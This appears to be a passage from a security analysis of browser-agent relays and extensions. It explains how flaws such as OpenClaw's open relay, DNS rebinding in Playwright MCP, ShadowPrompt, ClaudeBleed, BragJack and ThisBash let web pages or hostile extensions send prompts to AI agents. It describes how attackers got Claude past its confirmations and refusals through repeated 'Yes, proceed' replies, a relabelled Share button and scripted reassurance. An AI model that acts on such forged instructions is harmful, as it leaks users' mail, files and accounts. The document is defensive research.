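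The host still needs a connection to Claude Code. On macOS, according to *Claude in Chrome MCP Troubleshooting* by the security company Trail of Bits, the host creates a Unix socket. This connection point appears as a file on disk that other local programs can open. On Windows, Claude Code uses a named pipe for the same purpose.

This design is the best of the four at keeping out web pages. A script in a page can send requests to a port on 127.0.0.1, but it can't open a Unix socket or a named pipe. DNS rebinding doesn't help the script either, because there is no web server to reach. Protection from other programs depends on which ones have permission to open the socket or overwrite the configuration file. A program that can overwrite this file can make Chrome start a different host.

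Trail of Bits describes an accidental version of that substitution. Anthropic's desktop application installs its own host, which creates its socket in a different place from Claude Code's. If Chrome starts the wrong host, Claude Code can't find the extension, even though every program appears to be running.

A remote service may also be involved. Anthropic requires the extension and Claude Code to be signed in to the same organisation, and its instructions mention remote sessions that can upload files to the user's browser. A Unix socket can't connect two computers by itself, so those sessions presumably use an internet connection. The side panel also depends on Anthropic's servers, because a user can start a task in a tab and finish it on a phone, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

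Claude opens its own tabs and groups them, but they share the browser's logins. The main limit on Claude's reach is therefore a list of per-site permissions, which the extension normally checks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier can approve a browser action instead of the user. The extension then trusts the classifier's judgement and skips its own check for that action, unless the user's rules forbid the site.

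Claude Code ignores any setting in a project's folder that would turn on the browser connection, because a folder downloaded from a stranger shouldn't be able to connect an agent to someone's browser. Playwright, by contrast, accepts a valid token no matter where the settings file containing it came from.

### Who can connect at each hop

The last column lists the open tabs a caller can control directly. A caller can usually reach other accounts by opening their sites in one of those tabs, but Claude's site permissions may prevent it.

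| Hop | Who may connect | How the caller is identified | What a successful caller can do | Tabs in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application to Playwright MCP server | The application that starts the server | Direct connection to the program it started | Call the server's tools | The shared tab |
| Playwright to its relay | One client with the address | Random identifier | Send CDP commands | The shared tab |
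| Playwright extension to its relay | One client with the address | The same identifier | Receive commands and return page contents, true or false | None through the relay |
| Playwright relay to the extension | A relay that the user approves, or a server with the token | User's approval or token | Attach to a tab and control it | The tab the user picks, if the dialog appears |
| AI application to Playwriter relay | Programs on the computer | No secret by default; header checks block web pages | Run any Playwright code | Tabs where the user clicked the icon |
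| OpenClaw or its extension to the relay | Holders of the pairing key, and older clients for now | One-time proof or older token | Send or receive CDP traffic, depending on the side | The selected group or all ordinary tabs |
| Claude Code to native messaging host | Local programs able to open the socket or pipe | Access to the socket or pipe, plus a matching organisation | Request browser actions | Tabs in Claude's group |
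| Claude extension to native messaging host | Extensions named in the configuration file | Chrome checks the extension's ID | Exchange messages with the host | None through the host |

### How private a "local only" relay is

According to Playwriter's store page, its relay is "Local only" and "Nothing leaves your machine." The relay is local in the narrow sense that its server listens on a loopback address. But the claim that nothing leaves the machine is misleading for most users, because the AI application receives the page's text from the relay, including the text of any email the agent reads, and sends it to a model that usually runs on a company's servers.

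Users can also open some local relays to connections from other computers. The same store page advertises remote control over the internet, and Playwriter added support in version 0.0.62 for tunnels, which give a local server a public address. The token then matters a great deal, since anyone on the internet can try to connect. OpenClaw's first relay had an option to accept connections from outside the computer, intended for special setups such as Linux running inside Windows. Its documentation advised users to combine this option with a private network.

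Even a relay that never leaves the loopback address is exposed to pages in the user's browser. OSV's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that Playwright MCP servers before version 0.0.40 didn't check the Origin header, so a malicious page could use DNS rebinding to call the server's tools. The flaw was one hop before the relay, where the random identifier gives no protection. A page that can call the MCP server's tools doesn't need the relay's address, because the server already has it.

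Firefox's remote control server defends against rebinding attacks. By default, it accepts only connections that have no Origin header and whose Host header contains an IP address or a loopback name, according to Mozilla's *Security aspects of the Remote Agent*. In a rebinding attack, the Host header contains the attacker's domain, so the server rejects the connection.

Mozilla also assumes that it can do little to protect secrets from an attacker who can already run commands in the user's account. That is broadly true, but a relay can make such an attacker's work easier. Google has put considerable effort into stopping local programs from taking Chrome's cookies, but a relay that accepts any local program lets them use the logged-in session without the cookies. A malicious program must at least find Playwright's identifier or OpenClaw's key before it can use those relays, while Playwriter's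 default setup, as its developers describe it, requires no secret.

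## Why a connection from the same computer proves nothing about who sent it

Developers who let a relay accept commands without a secret usually argue that the connection comes from a loopback address, that only the user's own programs can connect from such an address, and that the relay can therefore trust the caller.

A loopback connection does start on the user's computer. The operating system gives a server the source address of each connection, and a program on another machine can't connect from 127.0.0.1 unless something on the user's computer, such as a tunnel, passes the connection along. It is therefore worth limiting a relay to loopback connections. OSV's *CVE-2026-43581* (2026) describes a relay for OpenClaw's sandboxed browser that had no such limit. Until version 2026.4.10, it listened on all of the machine's network interfaces and exposed CDP outside the sandbox.

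A connection from 127.0.0.1 can come from a website's script as well as from the user's own programs, because the browser runs scripts that other people wrote. When the malicious shop's script opens a connection to the relay, the browser makes that connection, so its source address is 127.0.0.1, the same as when the user's agent connects.

*Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) attributes the mistake to a conflict between two ways of deciding whether to trust a caller. Web security depends on which site a script came from, while a server that checks only the network address depends on which machine the script runs on. Such a server will therefore accept a script from a hostile site if it runs in a browser on the same computer.

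Malicious programs on the computer are another exception, since they also connect from 127.0.0.1. But an attacker must first get such a program onto the machine, whereas a script on a web page can run once the user opens the page.

### How a web page could take over OpenClaw's relay

OpenClaw's first extension relay had this flaw, tracked as CVE-2026-28458, from version 2026.1.20 until the developers fixed it in 2026.2.1. According to GitHub's *GHSA-MR32-VWC2-5J6H* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's advisory, the relay listened on port 18792 by default and accepted CDP commands at the path `/cdp`. Before opening a WebSocket there, the relay checked that the connection came from a loopback address, but it didn't require a secret or reject connections from web pages.

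The check looked reasonable because it would have kept out attackers elsewhere on the internet, even if the user had accidentally exposed the relay's port. Walker (2026) makes this point in *Malicious Websites Can Exploit Openclaw (aka Clawdbot) To Steal Credentials* before showing why the check failed. His company, ZeroPath, was among those that reported the flaw.

Suppose the user has the extension running and the mail open in one tab, then visits the malicious shop in another. The shop's script opens a WebSocket to the relay. The browser adds an Origin header naming the shop, but the relay ignores it. The script then asks for the identifier of the mail tab and sends a command to run JavaScript there. The relay forwards the command to the extension, which carries it out and returns the result to the shop.

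The script could collect session cookies this way and send them to the attacker. Walker points out that stolen cookies are especially valuable because the thief can skip two-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The script could also act inside the mail page, for example by sending a message.

The official rating in NVD (2026), the US government's database of software flaws, initially left out that second danger. VulnCheck, the company that supplied the rating, recorded a high risk to confidential data but no risk that an attacker could alter anything. The next day, it changed the risk of alteration to high.

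The advisory refers simply to "other open tabs". OpenClaw's instructions told users to click a toolbar button to share each tab, so the script may have been limited to shared tabs. That limit would have protected the user little, since whoever controls one tab can usually send it to another site where the user is signed in.

As a small fix, Walker suggested that the relay accept a WebSocket connection only if its Origin header named an approved extension or was missing. This would stop every web page, but not a program outside the browser, which can forge or omit the header.

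OpenClaw's developers went further by requiring callers to send a secret token, starting with version 2026.2.1. The relay also refuses connections while the extension is disconnected, and rejects any Origin header that doesn't belong to a Chrome extension. As the advisory describes it, the Origin check accepts any extension, whereas Walker's version listed approved ones. Another extension in the same browser could therefore pass this check, and only the token would keep it out.

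### Why an ordinary web server is harder to reach

The shop's script could attack OpenClaw's relay directly because the relay used WebSockets, and browsers leave it to the server to check the origin of a WebSocket connection. Luz notes that most WebSocket servers don't check it.

The browser does more to restrict ordinary web requests. As with Playwriter's relay, a page can send simple requests. These include POST requests containing plain text or web-form data, according to GitHub's *Localhost dangers*. But the page can't read the replies or send JSON without the server's permission.

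These rules would prevent the shop's script from using a local MCP server properly. MCP messages are in JSON, and the script would have to read the replies to learn which tools exist and what they return. DNS rebinding gets around both restrictions by making the browser treat the local server as part of the attacker's site.

The attack exploits DNS, the system that translates a domain name into a numerical address. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes how it works. Suppose the attacker owns `shop.example` and runs the DNS server that answers questions about it:

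1. The user opens a page on `shop.example`. The attacker's DNS server gives the shop's real address and marks the answer as valid for only a short time.
2. The browser loads the page and its script. The attacker serves them on the same port number that the local server uses, because a different port would mean a different origin.
3. When the answer expires, the script makes another request to `shop.example`. The browser looks up the name again, and this time the DNS server answers with 127.0.0.1.
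4. The browser connects to the local server. The scheme, host and port are the same as before, so it lets the script read the reply.

The browser makes this error because an origin contains a server's name but not its numerical address. GitHub gives the example of Deluge, a file-sharing program whose local web interface had a flaw that let anyone read files from the computer without logging in. A web page whose domain had been changed to point to the local server could have used the flaw to read a settings file containing a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

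During rebinding, the browser still treats the local server as `shop.example`, so it doesn't send the user's cookies for that server. A server that requires a login is therefore safe unless the attacker can also get past the login. Rebinding also fails against a server that uses HTTPS, because the local server's certificate doesn't match the attacker's domain.

Browsers also remember DNS answers for a while, which can delay or defeat the attack. According to GitHub, many people therefore consider rebinding too unreliable to be a real threat, although published tools now automate it.

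### How rebinding exposed Playwright MCP

Playwright MCP had this weakness before version 0.0.40. According to *CVE-2025-9611* (2026), an entry in GitLab's advisory database, an attacker has access to all of the server's tools.

A page using DNS rebinding could have told the server to open a mail site and return a snapshot of the inbox. The snapshot would have shown mail only if the browser profile was already logged in, and a fresh profile has no logins. The attack also required the developer to be running the server on a network port, which isn't the usual setup.

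NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check of the Origin header, but the fix checks the Host header, which contains the server name from the URL the browser requested. According to Miggo, which publishes analyses of software flaws, the server now refuses requests if that name isn't on a list of allowed hosts, much as Firefox's remote control server does.

The Host header is better to check here than the Origin header, because browsers send Host with every request but omit Origin from some requests they consider same-origin, such as a simple request to read a page. After rebinding, the browser considers the attacker's requests same-origin. However, a Host check alone would not have protected OpenClaw's relay, because the script there connected directly to 127.0.0.1, so the Host header was correct.

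Other MCP software had the same problem. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examines 24 confirmed MCP flaws made public by February 2026. Two involved DNS rebinding, the one in Playwright MCP and another in the TypeScript SDK, a library for building MCP software. The paper traces both to the early MCP specification, which defined the message format but left out several requirements for protecting the connection.

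The weakness may be more common than two out of 24. GitHub says that security scanners don't look for it because they would raise too many false alarms, and that developers often don't fix it after someone reports it.

MCP's documentation now advises servers to validate the Origin header on every connection, but developers don't always turn such checks on. Rapid7 describes an MCP server that added a list of allowed hosts in version 0.25.0. The list allows every host by default to avoid breaking existing setups. The server prints a warning at startup, but users who overlook it are still exposed.

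### Other mistakes in OpenClaw

The fix to OpenClaw's `/cdp` path didn't cover `/extension`, the separate path where the extension connected to the relay, which still accepted callers without a token. According to GitHub's *GHSA-pfv7-rr5m-qmv6* (2026), a program on the same computer could connect there and interfere with the relay. The developers required a token at both paths from version 2026.2.19. They kept the loopback and Origin checks as "defense-in-depth, not as authentication", meaning extra barriers that don't establish who the caller is.

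OpenClaw also wrongly trusted loopback connections that it made itself. To check whether a browser was available, it sometimes sent a request to a local port such as 9222. Miggo explains that OpenClaw included the Gateway's main token in these requests without checking what program was listening. A malicious program listening on the right port could therefore receive the token.

The Gateway's token was hard to guess, but OpenClaw was sending it to programs it hadn't identified. The developers later changed OpenClaw's first relay to use a token derived for its own port. They also stopped OpenClaw from sending even that token until it had confirmed that its own relay was listening.

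ClawJacked, a flaw in the Gateway itself, shows that trusting connections from the same computer can be dangerous even when a server requires a password. The Gateway listens on its own port, 18789, so the attack didn't require the browser extension. Luz found that a web page could try passwords very quickly because the Gateway relaxed several protections for local connections.

Each program that connects to the Gateway sends its client type. The Gateway checked the Origin header only for its web dashboard and chat widget, since the command-line tool and phone apps don't run in a browser. The malicious shop's script could send the command-line tool's type. The browser still sent an Origin header naming the shop, but the Gateway didn't check it.

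The script then had to guess the password. The Gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute and locked out anyone who exceeded that, but it didn't count attempts from a loopback address. In Luz's test, a script in a browser made more than 300 guesses a second. At that speed, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute. With the normal limit, it would take almost 17 hours, and the user would have to leave the page open the whole time.

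Even after a correct guess, the Gateway normally asks the user to approve each new device, but it skipped that step too for connections from a loopback address. The attacker could then read past conversations, give the agent instructions and change its settings. They could also send commands to the user's other connected devices, subject to each device's own rules.

OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) lists the flaw as affecting all versions before 2026.2.25. Luz says OpenClaw's security team rated it high severity and released a fix within 24 hours. GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) gives it a medium rating and calls it "serious, but conditional", because the user has to open a malicious page and the attacker has to guess the password.

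Having to guess the password limits an attacker more than needing the user to open a malicious page, since people open unfamiliar pages every day. The Gateway also lets users log in with a long random token, which nobody could guess at 300 attempts a second. But a medium rating seems too low for users with a short or common password.

### AutoJack and the agent's own browser

In the OpenClaw attacks, the user visits the malicious page. A browser agent that visits such a page can create the same danger if its browser runs on the same computer as a poorly protected local service.

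Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this with AutoGen Studio, its experimental program for building AI agents, and named the attack AutoJack. The researchers built an agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a malicious page. When the agent's browser opened it, a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio on the same computer and made it start the Windows calculator. An attacker could have started a harmful program instead, with all the permissions of the developer's account.

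The attack only needed the model to open the page, as the user had asked, without following any instructions on it. An attacker could use prompt injection to get an agent to visit the page, but training the model to ignore hidden instructions wouldn't stop the script once the page had loaded.

AutoGen Studio had a login system, but its developers had exempted the paths for MCP connections, expecting the code behind those paths to perform its own check. Nobody had written that check, so turning on logins protected the rest of the program but not the MCP connections. The MCP connection also let the caller specify which program to start as an MCP server, and AutoGen Studio started it without checking that it was one.

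Microsoft also says that AutoGen Studio accepted only connections with a localhost origin, and that the script passed this check because the agent's browser was on the same machine. That explanation is doubtful because, as Walker and Luz both explain, a browser puts the page's own site in the Origin header wherever the browser is running. A page from an attacker's domain should have failed the check.

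The attack worked in Microsoft's demonstration, so the program may not have applied its list of origins to WebSockets at all. Microsoft classifies the weakness as missing origin validation, which is consistent with this. A properly enforced Origin check does stop a malicious page in an agent's browser, but developers could conclude otherwise from Microsoft's account.

The flaw never reached AutoGen Studio's published package and affected only developers who built the program from its latest source code before the fix. AutoGen Studio now stores each MCP server's details itself, under a random identifier, so a caller can't put a command in the connection's address. It has also removed the exemption from the login check, though this doesn't help a developer who leaves logins turned off.

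OpenClaw had a related problem. GitLab's *GHSA-qmwg-qprg-3j38* (2026) reports that someone could use its browser controls to reach the local CDP service and read files through it.

Microsoft recommends running a browsing agent under a separate user account, in a container or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A separate account protects local services less than the other two options, because programs in different accounts on one computer normally share the same loopback address and a page in the agent's browser could still contact the developer's services. A virtual machine has its own loopback address, and so does a container in its usual configuration.

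### What Chrome's local network permission now covers

Browsers can also restrict these connections, but Chrome's loopback prompt didn't yet cover WebSockets when Luz published his findings in February 2026. A page could therefore try to connect to OpenClaw without the user seeing anything.

Chrome closed that gap in version 147, which Google's *Chrome 147* (2026) dates to 7 April. Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets*, a support page for software that tests network connections, confirms that the browser now enforces the rule. The rule applies on desktop computers and Android phones, but not in WebView, the component Android apps use to display web pages.

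The permission also covers requests for images and other parts of a page, as well as frames that load a local address. According to MDN, the restrictions also apply to WebTransport and WebRTC, two other technologies for exchanging data. Chrome 145 introduced separate permissions for the user's own computer and for other devices on the local network, according to Chromium. A site with permission to contact a network printer therefore doesn't automatically get access to a relay on the user's computer.

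Few websites need this access. Chromium found that roughly 0.1% of page loads involved a WebSocket to a local or loopback address, and some of those sites were probably checking visitors' computers for signs of fraud. A permission prompt from an online shop should therefore look unusual to most people.

It is less certain that users understand the prompt. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* gives the wording from version 142: "Look for and connect to any device on your local network." A user could reasonably take that to mean printers and televisions, and nothing in it suggests that the site might take control of the browser. QZ, which makes a local program that websites connect to, warns its customers that ignoring the prompt three times has the same effect as blocking the site, which is a safe result for a user who is unsure.

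Once the user clicks "Allow", the permission covers the whole loopback address. MDN describes no way to limit it to one port, so a site allowed to contact a harmless local program can also try to connect to a relay's port. An organisation that manages its employees' browsers can allow or block specific sites in advance.

The permission should be particularly effective against DNS rebinding. According to MDN, only pages loaded over a secure connection can ask for it, and local requests from other pages fail. If the local server uses plain HTTP, a rebound page must too, because otherwise the origins wouldn't match. Chrome should therefore refuse the page's requests without showing a prompt. However, GitHub has described a way around this type of restriction on Linux and macOS that uses the special address 0.0.0.0, so a local server still needs to check the Host header.

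Chromium's restrictions also don't cover pages served from a loopback address, meaning the user's own computer. They apply only to requests from a public website to a local or loopback address, and from a local website to a loopback address. If a developer downloads a stranger's project and previews it at localhost, the project's scripts can therefore contact a relay without a prompt.

Other browsers offer less consistent protection. Luz found that Firefox's restrictions included WebSockets from version 147, released in January 2026, but were on by default only for people using its strict tracking protection and were being rolled out gradually to others. Safari had no permission prompt, but it blocked unencrypted WebSockets from HTTPS pages, even to a loopback address. This would stop most websites from contacting a typical relay, but not pages loaded over plain HTTP.

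A relay's developer can't control which browser the user has or which button they click. The permission is a useful extra barrier, but the relay still needs to check its callers.

### Which repairs stop which callers

The table shows what each repair does on its own. "Web page" means a page that connects to the local server directly, without DNS rebinding. "Dialog" means an approval request from the relay or its extension, not Chrome's permission prompt.

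| Repair | Web page | Rebound page | Another extension | Local program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback check | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Origin check | Blocks WebSockets, but can miss simple requests | Blocks WebSockets, but can miss simple requests | Blocks it if the server checks the extension's ID | No protection, because the program can forge or omit the header |
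| Host check | No protection | Blocks it | No protection | No protection |
| Secret token | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it unless the extension can get the token | Blocks it unless the program can read the token |
| Dialog | Blocks it if the user declines | Blocks it if the user declines | Blocks it if the user declines | Blocks it if the user declines |

The loopback check stops none of the four callers because they are all on the user's computer. It still keeps out other computers, so a developer should keep it and add the other checks.

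An Origin check can miss simple requests if the server accepts callers without an Origin header, which it may have to do for programs outside the browser. A page that uses DNS rebinding can read the replies to these requests, unlike an ordinary web page, but a Host check blocks it. A server that changes something in response to a simple request, as Playwriter's relay once did, also needs a check that blocks such requests from ordinary web pages.

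The secret token is the only fix that can stop all four callers without relying on the user's judgement. It has to be long and random, because ClawJacked showed how quickly a script can guess a password. The developer also has to control where the software stores and sends the token.

A dialog can stop a caller that has obtained the token, but only if the user notices something wrong. The user is most likely to notice when the request is unexpected.

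These repairs protect only the connection to the local server. Another extension or a web page may also be able to send messages to the agent's extension inside the browser, and those messages never pass through the relay.

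## When an extension obeys the wrong sender

A web page can send messages directly to an extension only if the extension's developer has listed the page's site in the manifest, a file that describes the extension to Chrome. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic listed its own site, claude.ai, so that a page there could start a demonstration for new users.

A confused deputy is a program that has authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. The malicious shop's script can't read the user's mail, but Claude's extension can. If the script gets an instruction to the extension, and the extension opens the inbox to carry it out, the shop has used the extension's authority. OpenClaw's first relay was a confused deputy in the same way. The wrong sender can also be a local program. Hand (2026), in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, found that every account on a Windows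 workstation could open the named pipe to Claude's extension.

To prevent this, a developer has to know which site a message came from, which code on that site sent it, and whether a person meant it. Chrome gives an extension the address of the page that sent a message, which identifies the site. The address doesn't show which code sent the message, because all scripts that run as part of a page count as that page. Chrome also provides a flag that separates a real click from one made by a script, but this is only a clue to whether a person meant the message. Between December 2025 and May 2026, researchers reported flaws in Claude's extension in all three areas.

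### ShadowPrompt and the trusted subdomain

Koi Security, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions, found that Claude's extension accepted messages containing prompts and passed those prompts to Claude as though the user had typed them. Anthropic had built this feature for the introductory demonstration, but the extension accepted such messages from any address ending in ".claude.ai".

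That rule was looser than the same-origin policy, which separates claude.ai from a subdomain such as a-cdn.claude.ai. The extension treated the two the same, even though the subdomain hosted CAPTCHA code from another company, Arkose Labs. CAPTCHAs are the puzzles websites use to tell people from automated programs.

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov noticed a version number in the address of one of these puzzles. He tried earlier numbers and found an old copy still online. The old copy had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run a script inside someone else's page. It accepted messages from any website and inserted their text into the page without removing any code.

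An attacker's page could therefore load the old puzzle in an invisible frame and send it a script, which sent a prompt to Claude's extension. The user only had to have the extension and open the page. Koi says the extension had more than three million users. Koi demonstrated the attack by stealing a token that gave lasting access to a Google account's mail, files and contacts.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepted messages only from the exact address `https://claude.ai`. It closed the report later that month but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions would stay exposed until Arkose Labs repaired the puzzle, which it did on 19 February. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported the flaw in March under the name ShadowPrompt.

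The repair let the extension identify which site had sent a message. But the extension still passed any prompt from claude.ai to Claude, so its safety now depended on claude.ai running only Anthropic's code.

### ClaudeBleed and the other extensions

Anthropic doesn't control all the code that runs on claude.ai, because the user's other extensions may run content scripts there. Chrome normally runs a content script in an environment separate from the page's own scripts, but an extension's developer can choose to run it in the same environment as those scripts.

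LayerX, a browser security company, built an extension that did this. Its script sent Claude's extension the same type of message Yomtov had used. Chrome correctly identified the sender as claude.ai, and Claude's extension passed the prompt to Claude. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed.

To use the flaw, an extension needs a content script on claude.ai. An extension with access to every site, as many ad blockers have, could use it, but one that runs only on a weather site couldn't. LayerX describes the attacking extension as having no permissions at all, which makes the attack sound more widely available than it is.

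LayerX's extension used Claude to copy code from a private GitHub repository and share a Google Drive file with an outsider. It also had Claude summarise the last five emails in an inbox, send the summary to another address and delete the sent message.

Claude asked for confirmation before some of these actions. The script repeatedly sent "Yes, proceed", and Claude eventually went ahead, even when it had asked for a more specific answer. LayerX concludes that Claude didn't firmly tie each approval to the action it was meant for.

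Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. The researchers got around this by removing words such as "private" from the page, relabelling the "Share" button "Request feedback", and telling Claude to click it. Changing a Drive page would normally require a script running on Drive, so an extension that can run only on claude.ai may be unable to make these edits.

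LayerX reported ClaudeBleed on 27 April 2026, when version 1.0.69 was current. Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the problem and that a coming release would remove the code that received these messages. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code and added an approval request in Claude's side panel.

The side panel is a better place for an approval request than the web page, because another extension's script can't click anything in the panel. But LayerX found two ways to bypass the request. Claude never showed it if the user had chosen "Act without asking". In the default mode, "Ask before acting", the attacking extension could open a second side panel that behaved as though approvals were off.

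LayerX recommends that the page and the extension authenticate each other with tokens or signed requests. This would offer limited protection, since a script running as part of the page can generally use whatever secret the page uses. LayerX also recommends binding each approval to one action and accepting it only once. That looks more promising, provided the user gives the approval somewhere the page's scripts can't reach.

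### The forged click

Anthropic then restricted pages on claude.ai to nine tasks whose prompts are built into the extension, according to The Hacker News. A page can name one of these tasks but can't write its own prompt. Three of the tasks are practice exercises, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, Calendar, and latest Google Doc with its comments.

Manifold Security found that a script could still start the tasks. Claude's extension has a content script that waits for a click on a particular button on claude.ai, reads which task the button stands for, and opens the side panel with the matching prompt. Browsers attach an `isTrusted` flag to every click and set it to false when a script made the click. The extension didn't check the flag, so another extension could add the button to the page and click it without the user's involvement.

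Like ClaudeBleed, this flaw requires a second extension that can run a script on claude.ai, but its reach is much smaller. In "Ask before acting" mode, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, while in "Act without asking" mode the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second.

The higher score seems excessive, since the attacker can't write the prompt. LayerX had found that a script on claude.ai can't read the side panel, so it isn't clear how the attacker would collect what Claude reads there. The forged click, like cross-site request forgery, is most dangerous for tasks that change something. TechRadar reports that one of the nine tasks can modify sales leads in Salesforce. An attacker could also email the user a prompt injection and then forge the click that makes Claude read the mail.

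Manifold found a second weakness in how the side panel starts. The panel read its permission mode from its own address, and a certain value there turned approvals off. A red banner warned the user, but only after the session had begun. Manifold knew of no way for an outsider to set that address, and Anthropic closed the report, saying the extension sets it only for tasks the user has already told Claude to run unattended. That reasoning holds only while no other flaw lets an outsider set the address. LayerX had already bypassed approvals in version 1.0.70 by abusing how the side panel starts, so Manifold had good reason to want the setting moved out of the address.

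Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic closed the forged-click report too, saying it was covered by the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It then marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80. The Hacker News unpacked that version, checked all 90 of its JavaScript files and confirmed both weaknesses. As of 14 July, Anthropic had neither released a fix nor responded publicly.

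Anthropic says the side panel now starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. If the forged click still works in this mode, a user who has never changed the settings may have less protection than in the earlier default mode, which Manifold tested.

Manifold proposes a one-line fix that rejects any click a script made. Anthropic should add it, but it checks only where a click came from. A hostile script could place the real button under something the user was about to click, and the browser would mark the click as genuine. An extension with permission to use CDP could also send mouse input that the page can't distinguish from the user's.

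### BragJack and four other products

Other browser agents have weaknesses similar to those of Claude's extension. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a group of attacks on Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, explains that each browser gives its agent special powers and lets a trusted web component, such as Gemini's web app or a Perplexity page, direct it. An extension that can alter that component's code can therefore direct the agent.

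The user must first install the malicious extension. It needs permission to change pages and to use declarativeNetRequest, a Chrome function that lets extensions block or modify network requests. Ad blockers use the same function, so asking for permission to use it wouldn't look strange.

The French technology site Clubic reports in *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* that the extension weakened the protections on the Gemini app in Chrome and replaced one of the scripts the app loads. The new script sent Chrome the commands that Gemini would normally send. It could open local files, read pages and take screenshots, and Хакер adds that it might have reached the camera and microphone. Much as with the open relay, the attacker could give these commands without having to persuade a model to issue them.

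Comet had the same flaw that made ShadowPrompt possible. Its agent accepted commands from several Perplexity sites, including a test site with weaker protection than the main site. The test site normally redirected visitors there, but Weizman's extension blocked the redirect, inserted a script into the test page and gave the agent a prompt. The agent then opened the test account's mail, summarised the last five messages and sent the summary to another address.

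Edge has one mode in which the agent only thinks and another in which it acts. Weizman found a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two events. It let him insert a prompt while the agent was switching modes and then restore the agent's ability to act.

Weizman calls his method "prompt forcing". The attacker's text arrives through the channel reserved for the user's requests, unlike in prompt injection, so the model has far less basis for treating it as suspect.

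Google fixed its flaw in Chrome 143.0.7499.192, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge 150.0.4078.48. Хакер reports that Weizman received $20,500 in rewards for the five flaws, and that only the Chrome and Edge flaws were listed in CVE, the public list of software flaws, at the time of publication. Nobody had seen criminals use the technique.

### ThisBash and the step from a web page to the computer

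All of these attacks used the agent inside the browser. In November 2026, Weizman described an attack that ended with a command running on the user's computer. It used Dispatch, which lets people send tasks from a phone to Anthropic's desktop application, Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop can run commands on the computer where it is installed.

Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the site showed no link to Dispatch. Weizman explains in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension that controlled claude.ai could therefore send instructions to Claude Desktop in the user's name.

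The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) lists the conditions for the attack. The user must be signed in to claude.ai and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on, the application open and the computer awake. The extension must be able to run scripts on claude.ai. It could be malicious from the start, or a legitimate extension that received a compromised update or has a security flaw.

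In Weizman's test, the script opened Dispatch and sent four prompts asking Claude to install a package through npm, a tool that downloads JavaScript software. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognise the package. Posing as the user, the script reassured Claude, and Claude continued. npm lets a package run code during installation, and this package's code opened the computer's calculator. A real attacker could have stolen files or installed a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions on the computer.

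Claude asked for approval, but the requests appeared on the web page that the extension controlled. The script clicked any "Allow" button there once a second, so the attacker could approve their own orders. The approval request that Anthropic added after ClaudeBleed appeared in the side panel instead, where a script on claude.ai couldn't click it.

People who type their own prompts on such a page are also at risk from other extensions. *Top AI Tools Exposed to "Man‑in‑the‑Prompt" Browser Extension Attack* summarises an earlier LayerX finding that extensions can change the text in an AI tool's input box. With ThisBash, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to type anything.

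Weizman demonstrated the attack only with the browser and Claude Desktop on one computer. He says it would also work across two, because Dispatch connects every device signed in to the account. An extension on someone's home computer could then run commands on their work laptop if they used a personal Claude account on both. Forever Security says it has seen personal accounts set up this way on its customers' work computers.

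Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May. According to his company, Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had found itself. On 13 October, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November the flaw could still be exploited, and Anthropic stated on its help page that Dispatch was closed to new users but that some existing users could "keep using it for now".

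In *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw*, Lyons writes that Anthropic has taken no action to close the hole. That is fair for existing users, who were still exposed almost six months after the report, but Anthropic did limit the number of people at risk by closing the feature to new users. Weizman adds that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack, because they also let a website direct an agent on the computer. He reports no test of either, so this claim is weaker than the one about Dispatch.

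### Is a malicious extension already a compromise?

Apart from ShadowPrompt, every attack described here on a browser's agent or on Dispatch starts with a hostile extension in the user's browser. A vendor can reasonably object that such a user is already compromised. An extension with access to every site can read the user's inbox without using Claude.

Anthropic has made this kind of argument in related cases. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes a way to take full control of the virtual machine where Claude Cowork runs commands and remove the machine's network restrictions. Anthropic didn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer.

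Anthropic also declined to fix a flaw that let a calendar event trigger commands through Claude Desktop's add-ons. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose to install these add-ons and grant them permissions.

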